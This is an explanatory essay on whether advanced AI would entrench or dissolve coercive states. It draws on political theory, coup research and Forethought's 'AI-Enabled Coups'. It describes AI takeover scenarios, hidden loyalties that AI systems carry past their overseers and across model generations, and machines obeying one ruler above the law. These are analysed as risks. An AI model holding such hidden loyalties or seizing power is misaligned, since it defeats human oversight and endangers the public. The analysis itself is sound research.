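# Whether advanced AI would strengthen or dissolve coercive states

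## What is a coercive state, and what keeps it in power?

A coercive state is a government that secures obedience through the threat or use of force. Every state does this to some degree. People pay their taxes, for example, partly because they would be punished if they didn't. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to carry out the threat, officials to administer it, and workers to fund it. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change that dependence, but writers disagree about how. Some expect rulers to be able to do without their soldiers and officials, which would make those rulers very hard to remove. Others expect machines to make central force unnecessary by helping people settle matters by agreement, or to reject coercion themselves and talk people out of it.

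Most of these arguments concern AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) sets the bar at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend for it. The definition doesn't specify which people, so an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with the dictator.

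### Force, consent and services

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a human community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical ...". He defined it by its means rather than its aims because political associations have at some time taken on nearly every task. Under this monopoly, others, such as nightclub bouncers, may use force only as far as the state permits. "Legitimate" here means that people regard the force as rightful, whether or not the state deserves that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry calls this the descriptive sense of the word.

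Weber wrote that force is "certainly not the normal or the only means" of the state. People obey out of fear and hope of reward, but also because they accept a claim to authority, which may rest on tradition, a leader's personal magnetism or legal rules.

Force has to be distinguished from two other things that hold people to a state, their consent and the services it provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) entry describes a dispute about consent between John Locke and David Hume. Locke argued that people can consent tacitly, and on one reading, anyone who stays in a country and enjoys its benefits has agreed to obey. Hume compared such a person to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who stays only because the alternative is to jump into a stormy sea. His staying doesn't show that he agreed to be there. Hume thought people owe the state obedience anyway,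 because of the public benefit it brings. Defenders of Locke reply that people often make binding commitments to escape something terrible, as soldiers do when they surrender. Whichever side is right, people can value the courts and roads without having agreed to the government that runs them, and they can fear the police without valuing either service.

AI could affect a state's force, its public services and its people's consent separately. If private systems settled disputes better than courts do, people would have one less reason to support the state, but its police would be as strong as before. If people suddenly stopped believing in the government, it would lose their consent, but the roads it built would still be there.

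Every state uses force, so coercion is a matter of degree, and even democracies are coercive to some extent. Some of them rank high when measured by the share of national income they collect in tax. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) puts that share at close to half in western and northern Europe and at less than a tenth in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa. European governments enforce their taxes with fines, seizures and prison. They have high state capacity, which is the ability to make and enforce decisions, collect revenue and supply services, but courts and elections can check how they use it.

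Authoritarian practices also occur in democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems from first idea to current use, including licence-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. The researchers found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in varying mixtures, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. Among them were administrative data repurposed for policing and human oversight that users ignored. Six systems, chosen partly because public documents on them existed, are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that the problem isn't confined to dictatorships.

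### What a ruler depends on

Weber argued that ruling any large population takes a staff and the material means of administration, such as money, buildings and weapons. Pay and honour keep the staff loyal, and he called their fear of losing these the decisive basis of their solidarity with the ruler. He also noted that a feudal vassal brought his own arms and paid for the courts in his district, so his lord had to share power with him, whereas a modern official owns neither the money he pays out nor the guns in the armoury. Officials and soldiers lost ownership of the means of rule over several centuries, but they kept the ability to stop working, which rulers would remove by replacing them with obedient machines.

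Any ruler needs six supports, which come from the staff and means that Weber described, the people being governed, and neighboring states. There are historical cases of each support failing.

| Support | What it gives the ruler | A case of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Armed personnel | Threats that people believe | Russia, 1917. Soldiers of the Petrograd garrison mutinied and joined the crowds. Nicholas II abdicated within days. |
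| Officials | Orders that turn into action | Germany, 1920. Troops seized Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp, but civil servants refused his orders and the central bank refused him money. A general strike helped finish the coup in under a week. |
| Revenue | Pay for soldiers and officials | France, 1788. The crown could not raise enough in loans or taxes. It suspended part of its payments and summoned the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. Revolution followed. |
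| Information | Knowledge of what to tax, whom to watch and what is going wrong | China, 1958–61. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain on the strength of the reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. |
| Obedience | A population that mostly complies unwatched | Britain, 1990. Millions of people refused to pay the poll tax, a flat local charge. It helped to bring down Margaret Thatcher, and the next government scrapped it. |
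| Standing against rival states | Survival from one decade to the next | Poland–Lithuania, 1772–95. The nobles had kept the crown's army and revenue small. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves until nothing remained. |

Some of the six are more urgent than others. Chinese Communist rule survived the famine, and the British state was barely affected by the end of the poll tax, but the Tsar lasted less than a week without his garrison. In nonviolent uprisings, the military ultimately decides whether the regime survives, according to an essay assigned by the Saylor Academy, an online education provider, that draws on forty cases between 1946 and 2014 in which mass protest confronted a dictator.

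The way autocrats fall has changed. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) covers how autocrats left office from 1946 to 2012. Coups accounted for about half of ousters in the 1960s and 1970s, but below 10 percent in the last decade of the data. The share of exits through revolt (protests, strikes, riots) tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent, and revolts made up a quarter of ousters in 2010–12, a short window that includes the Arab uprisings. Both coups and successful revolts depend on the choices of armed people, because a coup needs them to turn on the ruler and a revolt needs enough of them to decline to shoot.

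Whether democracy follows an autocrat's fall depends a good deal on how the autocrat is removed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45 percent of revolts and 10 percent of coups. On these figures, most autocrats who fall are replaced by another autocrat, so the fall of a coercive ruler is weak evidence that people will end up free.

### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson develop a theory about that gap between losing a despot and gaining liberty. They use Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's word for the all-powerful state, to describe two ways a state can go wrong. A despotic Leviathan is too strong for society to restrain, while an absent one is too weak to keep order, protect rights or supply basic services. Liberty survives in the corridor between them, where state and society are both strong enough to check each other.

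Acemoglu and Robinson later put the idea into a formal model. Two players each hold a stock of capacity between 0 and 1. The elite that controls the state has $s$. Society has $x$, its ability to organise and act together. Both stocks decay unless their owners keep investing. When the two sides clash, the elite wins if

$$s \ge x + \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is a random draw that stands for luck. Suppose the sides are closely matched. Then a little extra capacity can easily decide the contest, and both invest hard. If one side is far ahead, a little extra changes almost nothing, and both slacken. The model adds one more assumption, that capacity costs more to build from a low base. A state with no tax office has to train, pay and station its collectors before they bring in anything.

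This produces three stable resting points. In the first, which Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state, each side pushes the other until both reach full capacity, $x = s = 1$. In the second, despotism, society's capacity drops to zero and the state's settles somewhere below 1. In the third, the state's capacity drops to zero and society keeps some of its own. The despotic state ends up *less* capable than the inclusive one because society no longer pushes it.

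That last result is comforting, but advanced AI may weaken it. In the model, a despotic elite stops building state capacity when further control is no longer worth the cost. If AI made administration cheaper, the elite would build more capacity before stopping.

The theory's account of shocks matters most for AI. When something strengthens the state, such as a new military technology, the effect depends on where the country started. A country with a weak state may move into the corridor, while one already in the corridor may be pushed out of it into despotism. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with early modern Europe. Brandenburg-Prussia and Switzerland had shared the institutions of the Holy Roman Empire, and Switzerland and Montenegro both had mountains and clans. The three differed mainly in how strong their states were to begin with. Prussia ended up with a despotic state, Switzerland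 with an inclusive one, and Montenegro with hardly any state until the twentieth century. Three chosen cases can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not that it explains most of history.

Bullock and colleagues treat AGI as a shock of this kind that affects the state and society at once. It could give the state cheap surveillance and automated systems that do officials' work without tiring. As these systems take over decisions that thousands of officials used to make, control would pass by default to the few people who direct them, unless someone deliberately designs in wider control. These changes push towards the despotic Leviathan. But if AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among governments, people may find the state slow and irrelevant, and those who mean harm gain tools to overwhelm it, which pushes towards the absent Leviathan.

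In this theory, a free society stays in the corridor only while the state and society are in balance. Nothing ensures that both gain power at the same speed, so a free society could leave the corridor on either side. By the same logic, strengthening society could help a country under a despot, and strengthening the state could help a country where the government barely functions. Bullock and colleagues also describe a possible good outcome, with better public services and more responsive government. They argue from mechanisms and do not estimate which effect would be larger.

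The model is also hard to apply to AI because it treats society as a single player. Three unaccountable companies with powerful AI would greatly increase the power held outside government but do little to help ordinary people organise. On the diagram, a gain in corporate power and a gain in people's ability to organise would both appear as a stronger society.

It is also unclear exactly where the corridor's edges lie. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four AI models score twelve countries from 0 to 10 on each axis, decade by decade up to 2020. The models placed most countries where the book does. One gave India about 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about 3.2 for both. China and Iran were rated as state-dominated. But when Songhori compared the decade-to-decade changes in state power with an index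 of expert judgements, the correlation was near zero for most countries, partly because that index tracks only control of territory. The edges drawn on the maps are illustrative. Whether a country is "in the corridor" is a judgement, and governments have no threshold they can use to tell when they are about to leave it.

### Four outcomes that "dissolve" runs together

To say that AI will dissolve the coercive state could mean several things, and living through them would feel very different.

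Advanced AI might strengthen the state rather than dissolve it, leaving its monopoly of force intact while removing the ruler's need for anyone's cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators currently need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but that AI following their commands could do that work instead.

People who welcome the dissolution of coercive states usually have in mind a freer society with a smaller state. Government gives up tasks because people no longer need force to get them done, and individuals keep their safety and their rights. This would be hard to achieve, but it would not be anarchy, a word Weber reserved for a condition in which no social institution uses violence. A smaller state would fall well short of that condition because somebody would still have to stop the strong from preying on the weak.

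If nobody does, the result is private domination after state failure. The government shrinks here too, so this might at first be hard to tell from the hopeful case. Force passes to companies, militias or whoever controls the machines, and people keep obeying out of fear, with no vote and no court to appeal to. This need not involve violence at first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a world in which taking part in society requires AI systems that a handful of corporations control. It argues that individuals lose much the same freedom to act whether power is concentrated in states or corporations.

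In the last case, no human rules. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the power of autonomous AI neither comes from law nor needs the state's authorisation, and that it may bypass the state except where the state is a customer. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses the economics of predatory government to examine how such a ruler would treat its subjects. Suppose a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare, is too strong to punish and leaves people nowhere to flee. The worst outcome still requires it to be short-sighted. If it is patient, Thompson shows, it will behave as a "rational autocrat" and take only part of what people produce, since taking everything would leave less to take later.

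This gives humanity some protection only while people make something useful to the machine. A superintelligence that could produce everything more efficiently by itself would have little reason to keep its subjects productive, just as a king with a gold mine has little reason to look after his peasants. Even in Thompson's milder case, the human state is gone and people still have to give part of their output to a power they cannot refuse.

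## What is the argument that AI would dissolve coercive states?

People who expect AI to dissolve coercive states make three separate arguments, each about rulers losing a different thing they need. The first is that machines will persuade people to stop obeying. The second is that cheap technology will put people and their money out of the government's reach. The third is that AI will make agreements so easy to reach that nobody will need a central authority to give orders. Popular versions often mix these arguments together and leave out the steps most likely to fail.

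### Machines that talk people out of coercion

The argument from values and persuasion needs five premises:

1. Greater intelligence leads a mind to reject coercion.
2. Machines that reject coercion argue against it in public, and their owners don't retrain them or switch them off.
3. The machines convince most people, including soldiers and officials.
4. Convinced people stop obeying, and the state cannot carry on without them.
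5. People then live by voluntary arrangements instead of finding a new ruler.

In its strongest form, the argument is that if people put up with coercion because they wrongly think it necessary, an AI that could patiently teach them and answer every objection would remove their reason for putting up with it.

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the English philosopher William Godwin described how coercive government might dissolve in stages, without machines. A national assembly at first has to command its districts, but later only needs to invite them to cooperate and explain why. Local juries likewise come to recommend settlements instead of imposing them. Eventually people can do without juries and every other public institution, because "the reasonings of one wise man" would work as well as those of twelve.

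Godwin thought people would listen to good advice because they aren't naturally vicious. In his view, they ignore it because they have learned that neighbours, parents and governors who claim to care about them usually want something from them. If society were simple enough for everyone to see what was just, that suspicion would fade. Public disapproval would make the few who still did wrong uncomfortable enough to move away.

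The modern argument replaces the wise man with a machine. Godwin wanted to "remove the necessity of implicit faith". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) entry gives private judgment and candid public discussion a central role in his theory. But if millions of people stopped obeying their government on the advice of a system whose reasoning they couldn't check, they would be trusting the machine on faith. It would become a new authority, so the fifth premise would fail because the third held so strongly.

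The fourth premise is older still. Étienne de La Boétie, a French writer, argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, that a tyrant has only the eyes and hands that his subjects lend him. They don't need to attack him, because he falls if they stop supporting him. La Boétie thought they rarely do so partly out of habit and partly because many of them profit from the tyranny. Five or six favourites profit from the tyrant, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand under those. Anyone hoping to end a tyranny by persuasion therefore has to convince many people who make their living from it.

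The other premises are just as doubtful. Philosophers dispute whether intelligence has any such effect on values. The anarchist writer William Gillis discusses this question in *No, no, no. What if we're not doomed that way?* (2019), a reply to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Chatbots can shift political opinions in experiments, but getting people to mutiny would take much more than changing their opinions.

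### Technology that puts people out of reach

The diffusion argument doesn't require anybody to change their mind about the state. Its premises are:

1. AI gives individuals and small groups abilities that used to take a large organisation.
2. These abilities help people escape or resist control more than they help the state exercise it.
3. The state cannot stop them from spreading at a price it is willing to pay.
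4. A state that cannot tax or punish people has to shrink or bargain with them.
5. The people who gain most don't use their new power to dominate everyone else.

Timothy May (1988) made an early version of this argument about encryption in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*. He predicted that two people would be able to trade and sign contracts without knowing each other's legal identity, relying on reputation to keep each other honest. A government can't easily tax or regulate a transaction it can't see, and May expected computers to become fast enough within ten years to make the change "essentially unstoppable". He accepted that the same tools would help thieves and spies, and could even support a market for assassinations.

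In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the American investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, turned this into a theory of history. They argued that the size of states depends on how profitable large-scale violence is. In their view, once people can earn a high income anywhere with a portable computer and a satellite link, a government that taxes too heavily drives away the people who pay it the most. They expected governments' capacity to tax to fall by 50 to 70 percent and the nation-state to dissolve. They also thought crime would rise and that gangs, drug lords and renegade covert agencies would take over much of the violence, which is close to the private domination that can follow state failure.

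In *Transhumanism Implies Anarchism*, Gillis makes the most radical version of the argument, that advanced technology leaves a choice between total surveillance and a society without rulers. Gillis reasons that an attacker needs to find only one weak point, while a defender has to guard them all, and that every new tool adds more weak points. To stop people printing rifles or engineering viruses at home, a government would have to watch every device, workshop and laboratory.

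The third premise is doubtful, because total surveillance is one of the options. Gillis admits that a government could route the whole internet through approved servers and put a back door into every device, and expects rulers to fight for their power. The point about attackers can also support the opposite conclusion, because a hobbyist who can release a plague threatens the neighbours as much as the state, and frightened neighbours may well ask for more policing.

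### What became of the forecasts

May and *The Sovereign Individual* made predictions specific enough to check. The economist Glen Weyl (2022) went through the book's claims one by one in *Sovereign Nonsense*. *The march of the sovereign individuals* (Rhodes, 2021) was more sympathetic but found that states had proved remarkably resilient.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| May: within about ten years, nobody can stop untraceable trade | Encrypted messages and hidden markets exist, but banks and tax offices can still see most trade |
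| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: taxing capacity falls by 50–70 percent | Weyl found that government revenue had hardly moved as a share of national income |
| Governments can no longer redistribute income on a large scale | Weyl saw no overall trend after 2005 in how far taxes and benefits reduced inequality in 24 rich countries |
| Canada, Belgium and Italy break up | All three remain whole |
| Private digital money, backed by real gold, replaces state money | Digital currencies appeared, mostly without gold behind them. Weyl put them at a fraction of a percent of world commerce at most |
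| By 2025, everyone can see that a superstate doesn't work | The United States, China and the European Union are still here |

May had some successes. In *Cyphernomicon*, written more than six years after the manifesto, he could point to working anonymous remailers (services that strip the sender's identity from a message) and to reputation-based systems. Rhodes credits Davidson and Rees-Mogg with foreseeing a nationalist backlash among people whom the new economy left behind. Both forecasts were more accurate about the technology than about how governments would respond to it.

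The investor Peter Thiel, an admirer of the book, conceded in his 2020 preface that Davidson and Rees-Mogg had missed the rise of China. They had offered Hong Kong as a model of the places that would flourish, and China's government crushed it. Thiel thinks this raises the stakes more than it refutes their argument, since the trends they described are still at work. But if the same trends can produce either a free Hong Kong or a crushed one, they are a poor basis for predicting which will happen.

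The main reason for the failure is that encryption hides messages much better than it hides people. Most people have a home address and an employer who reports their wages and often deducts the tax before paying them. Someone who earns digital currency usually has to change it into ordinary money to pay the rent, and the state can license the exchanges. Governments also fought encryption itself, with export controls and demands for back doors, but they could tax people through their homes, employers and currency exchanges without breaking any codes.

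AI might change that, because a software agent can earn and trade without a house or an employer. But AI could also help the tax office read everyone's records. Forecasts that encryption would free people from tax were wrong, even though encryption exists to keep things hidden. This doesn't prove that AI will fail in the same way, but those who expect it to free people from tax need to explain why it would help evaders more than encryption did.

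Some libertarians now say that the result depends on who holds the technology. Finn Andreen, in Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* (2025), asks who holds any new instrument of power. He thinks television strengthened the ruling minority, while social media has strengthened the majority. AI could help ordinary people read budgets and check what officials tell them, or it could help officials watch them, and he expects much to depend on whether AI is open, decentralised and encrypted. George Ford Smith makes the same point in Mises Wire's *We're Freaking Doomed without Freedom from State Rule* (2026). He thinks AI could be one of history's great liberating tools if it is spread among competing users, but the most efficient instrument of tyranny ever made if it is combined with state power.

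This position is easier to defend than May's but much weaker, because it claims only that technology might dissolve the state if ownership is spread widely enough, not that it will. Thiel's preface also leaves the outcome open. He calls cryptography "libertarian" and AI "communist", because AI could in theory let a government control a whole economy from the centre. He thinks the future may lie somewhere between the two, depending on what people do now.

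Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, point out that Thiel has nonetheless profited greatly from the technology he calls communist. Palantir, the data company he co-founded, won a contract initially valued at £330 million with Britain's National Health Service and a $30 million contract to build a platform for US immigration enforcement. Gane and Burrows argue that the people drawn to *The Sovereign Individual* are less interested in abolishing government than in freeing it from democratic control and selling it services. They trace shared ideas and connections, and don't claim to show that the book caused any of this. But the contracts do show that concentrated private ownership can leave the state better equipped.

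### Agreements that replace orders

In the coordination argument the state doesn't lose a fight. People simply stop needing it:

1. States give orders largely because agreements among many people have high transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing an agreement.
2. AI brings those costs close to zero.
3. Cheap agreements also work where somebody gains by refusing or cheating.
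4. Governments hand over their tasks once people have a better alternative.
5. Those who enforce the agreements don't become rulers themselves.

A town might need a planning authority, for example, because ten thousand residents can't all negotiate with a builder over what he should pay them for the noise. If software could do this for them overnight, the authority would have less to do. Krier, one of Bullock's co-authors, has proposed AI agents that would bargain for people in this way. *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the state as a "tragic necessity" but suggests that AI may one day perform enough of its core functions to make new kinds of civilisation possible.

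Patrik Schumacher, an architect, has described in detail how people might live without a state. He doesn't discuss AI in his essay, but he credits computing with creating an economy that changes too quickly for governments to manage. He hopes that political parties will persuade voters to shrink the state in steps, and that the prosperity from each step will win support for the next. Entrepreneurs could also set up nearly sovereign zones for others to copy, and large states could break up into small ones that compete for residents.

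In the resulting stateless society, nearly everyone would subscribe to a private protection agency that works like an insurer. If a burglar robbed a subscriber, the agency would cover the loss and seek compensation from the burglar. When two agencies disagreed, they would choose an arbitrator. Anyone who defied the ruling would lose protection and pay more for it elsewhere, and banks, utilities and internet providers might cut him off. As precedents, Schumacher cites medieval merchants, who maintained their own commercial law for centuries, and early stock markets in Holland and England, which excluded cheats because the state wouldn't enforce the markets' deals. AI could plausibly make all of this cheaper, from drafting contracts to checking a stranger's reputation.

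The merchants and stock traders feared exclusion because they wanted to go on trading. Exclusion would matter much less to a violent man with no business to lose. Schumacher replies that violent crime will all but disappear along with the welfare state, which he blames for it. That is hard to believe, because western Europe has some of the world's largest welfare states and some of its lowest murder rates. The punishments would also leave a person with very little freedom, even if nobody touched him, because he would have no bank account, electricity or internet access. Schumacher asks whether such a system would be a utopia or a dystopia, and answers that we should compare it with police brutality and prison.

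Schumacher also thinks it practically impossible for a protection agency to turn itself into a state, because rival agencies would resist. Elsewhere he argues that agencies could never go to war with each other, because they would have no standing armies and their security staff would refuse to act as soldiers. These claims are hard to reconcile, since rivals who can't fight could do little to resist an agency that can. The second claim also depends on human employees who can refuse to fight. An agency with obedient machines wouldn't face that restraint, so advanced AI could remove one of the main safeguards in his plan.

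Honduras has already tested whether governments will give up control. In 2013 it passed a law allowing largely self-governing zones, to attract foreign investment. A later government campaigned against the zones and repealed the law, and the head of Próspera, one of the zones, sued the country for damages. Schumacher notes that a treaty protects the zone's investments, so even this attempt to escape the state relied on an agreement between states.

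### How likely is the whole chain?

The persuasion argument works only if all five of its premises are true. Suppose each has a 70 percent chance, and suppose they are independent, so that learning that one is true tells you nothing about the rest. The chance that all five are true is

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

Someone can therefore think each premise is 70 percent likely and still give the conclusion only a 17 percent chance. For the conclusion to have a 50 percent chance, each premise would have to be about 87 percent likely. The 70 percent is only an illustration, as nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

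Independence is a strong assumption. The rule that always holds is

$$P(A_1,\ldots,A_5) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_5 \mid A_1,\ldots,A_4)$$

where $A_1$ to $A_5$ are the premises and each factor is the chance of one premise given that all the earlier ones are true. If the 70 percent figures already take the earlier steps for granted, the answer is 17 percent whether or not the premises are independent. If they describe each premise on its own, the true answer could lie anywhere between 0 and 70 percent.

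The chance that all five premises are true would be higher than 17 percent if a single fact made them all true. Godwin believed that reason can persuade any mind that listens honestly. If he was right, machines would reject coercion, people would accept their arguments, and nobody would need a new ruler afterwards. Suppose there is an even chance that he was right, and that each premise is 95 percent likely if he was and 45 percent likely if he wasn't. Each premise is still 70 percent likely overall, but the chance that all five are true rises to about 40 percent.

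Some of the argument's assumptions make others less likely to hold. An AI that rejects coercion might also refuse to manipulate people, and so persuade fewer of them. The more persuasive it is, the more reason its owners have to silence it. And if AI can convince a whole nation, it can perhaps also do the work of soldiers and officials, in which case mass disobedience would hurt the ruler much less than La Boétie supposed.

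Multiplying premises can also mislead. Almost any prediction looks very unlikely if a critic splits it into enough steps, especially if the critic forgets to assume the earlier steps when judging the later ones. The calculation also covers only one route. A state might lose control through diffusion or easier agreement even if no machine persuaded anyone. If there were three independent routes, each with a 17 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 42 percent.

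But the three routes aren't independent, because each finally assumes that nobody takes the old ruler's place. The historical evidence goes against that assumption, since most of the fallen autocrats in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures were followed by another autocrat.

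## Could a ruler replace soldiers and officials with obedient machines?

A ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer of his subjects to act as his eyes and hands, in La Boétie's phrase. How much safer that would make him depends on how much the risk of people refusing orders has restrained rulers, and on whose orders the machines would follow.

### How refusal stops a ruler

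On 26 February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment obeyed an order to fire on demonstrators in Petrograd and killed dozens of them. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again. They killed their captain and went to ask regiments in neighbouring barracks to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had gone over to the crowds.

Refusal to obey doesn't always spread. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The government imprisoned him, and his troops went in under other officers.

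The political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory of military coups helps to explain the difference. His book *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that neither the stronger side nor the more popular side always wins. Most soldiers want to avoid a civil war and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

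That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior officers together, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and count on nobody objecting.

On this account, a tenth of an army can beat the rest if the rest think everyone else has joined it. An unpopular ruler can survive for years because each soldier expects the others to enforce his orders, but once people expect refusal, he can lose before anybody disobeys. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes this happening in Moscow in August 1991. The hard-line Communists who had seized power had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they called off their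 attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey.

Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks it gives too little weight to what soldiers believe. Officers in Ghana told Singh that their politics had little to do with which side they chose, but seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana. In Tokyo in 1936, undecided officers were starting to lean towards a group of rebels when the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. Officers who thought him divine could no longer join the rebels. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

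The outcome of a coup depends on thousands of people whom neither the ruler nor the plotters fully control, whether those people act mainly on their own beliefs or on guesses about what others will do. Officials limit rulers in the same way, though less dramatically. They can work slowly, leak documents or resign, and in 1920 German civil servants helped defeat the Kapp Putsch by ignoring Kapp's orders.

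### Did mass armies make democracy possible?

Some writers think that rulers' dependence on soldiers gave ordinary people the vote as well as protecting them from massacre. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that when highly trained horsemen in armour dominated war, autocracies could supply them more easily than democracies could. It says that guns then made large numbers of ordinary men decisive, which favoured states that could motivate them. If drones and robots now do the fighting, a state's strength may no longer depend on its popularity.

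Some evidence supports this. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners had argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. But the dates don't fit well over a longer period. One commenter on the essay points out that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the knight's dominance by about 1500, but democracy had not followed. Mass armies have also served despots. The French Republic introduced mass conscription in 1793, and eleven years later its army was serving an emperor. Hitler and Stalin each conscripted millions of men.

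Another commenter argues that skill and organisation matter more than numbers. The heavy infantry of Athens were citizens with property, a class large enough to need a vote and organised enough to demand one. On this view, if an army needs many skilled drone pilots, the pilots can bargain, but if it mainly needs one company's AI model, only a few hundred people can.

A mass army probably gives people bargaining power, but they can use it only if they can organise. Losing that power would weaken a democracy but not necessarily end it. A ruler who also no longer needed people's work would have even less reason to bargain with them.

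The longest dispute in the comments under the essay is about whether robots could hold territory. One commenter maintains that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. That limits a ruler who wants a working economy much more than one who wants only the mine. Human soldiers have sometimes refused to carry out massacres, but robots might not refuse. Rulers have long tried to keep police from sympathizing with the people they control by recruiting them from a different ethnic group. The essay suggests that autonomous weapons would let rulers avoid the problem of sympathy on a large scale.

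### How a few people could come to command the machines

The most detailed account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers, and AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. It also assumes that companies could run millions of copies of such an AI. Nothing like this existed when the report came out. The argument covers democracies as well as autocracies. It doesn't require one company to be far ahead, although that would make a coup easier. The report relies on mechanisms and invented scenarios, so it can show how a coup might happen but not how likely one is.

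The simplest mechanism is singular loyalty, in which an institution's AI systems put obedience to one leader or a small group above the law. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. Suppose a government is rushing to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state is the commander-in-chief, so it seems natural for the robots to obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but don't specify which comes first if the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order.

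Today's military AI is built to follow instructions, but human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If robots that only follow instructions replace those operators, that check disappears. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but that he couldn't be confident its wording would rule out a robot army loyal to the president.

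AI could also replace officials, probably sooner than soldiers, because much official work needs no robot body. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap and loyal AI, a leader could use those powers selectively against opponents and replace the people in institutions meant to restrain him, such as electoral commissions.

An AI with a secret loyalty would act more like a spy, appearing to serve the army or the ministry while serving someone else, most plausibly a senior executive at the company that made it. If the company used AI to build its next AI, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually into military systems. In 2025 Forethought judged that such attempts would be crude and easy to discover, but was unsure whether methods of hiding a loyalty would improve faster than methods of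 detecting one.

Davidson sees other obstacles to a company coup. Someone might test an old copy of the model five years later and expose the scheme. An army would run hundreds of AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and a company might find it very hard to keep secret control of them all. A president faces neither problem, because he can openly demand loyal machines and claim a right to them.

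The third mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Few companies can afford to build the most capable AI, and they use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead. Within a company, executives might demand unrestricted use of a model that their staff could use only under supervision. A small group could then get advice on strategy, or help in breaking into military computers, that nobody else could match. The AI could also help them install loyal machines, for example by advising a head of state on how to get the machines past parliament.

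In coercive states, singular loyalty is the most worrying of these because it needs the least technical skill and rulers already have the authority to ask for it. Davidson thinks China and Russia are especially vulnerable because their leaders have already removed many of the checks that a democratic leader would have to overcome.

### Ten units and ten copies

A simple calculation shows what a ruler gains from replacing many people with one model. Suppose he orders ten human units to clear a square, and the operation fails unless all ten comply. Each unit complies with probability 0.8, and each decides independently. The chance that the order succeeds is

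$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

Now suppose ten copies of one AI model replace the units, and the model has an 80 percent chance of obeying such an order. The copies share the same training, so they all comply or all refuse. The order now succeeds 80 percent of the time, even though each copy is no more likely to obey than a human unit was.

The 11 percent figure assumes that the ruler needs every unit. If any eight of the ten were enough, the order would succeed about 68 percent of the time. Real units also influence one another. In Petrograd each regiment's refusal encouraged the next, which is why a whole garrison can change sides in a day. Copies of a model may also differ slightly, because each sees a different part of the scene and may receive the order in different words.

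More importantly, a ruler can find out in advance what a model will do. He can give the order to a copy in private as often as he likes, and have the model retrained if it refuses. Rehearsing a massacre with a regiment would risk the mutiny he fears. Whoever controls the model's training can also push its 80 percent figure towards 0 or 100, so whether the machines would fire on a crowd might be settled years in advance.

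Buying machines from several suppliers restores part of the check that soldiers and officials provided by being able to refuse orders. If an order needed three independently trained models to comply, and each had an 80 percent chance of complying, it would succeed about 51 percent of the time.

### Safeguards and their weak points

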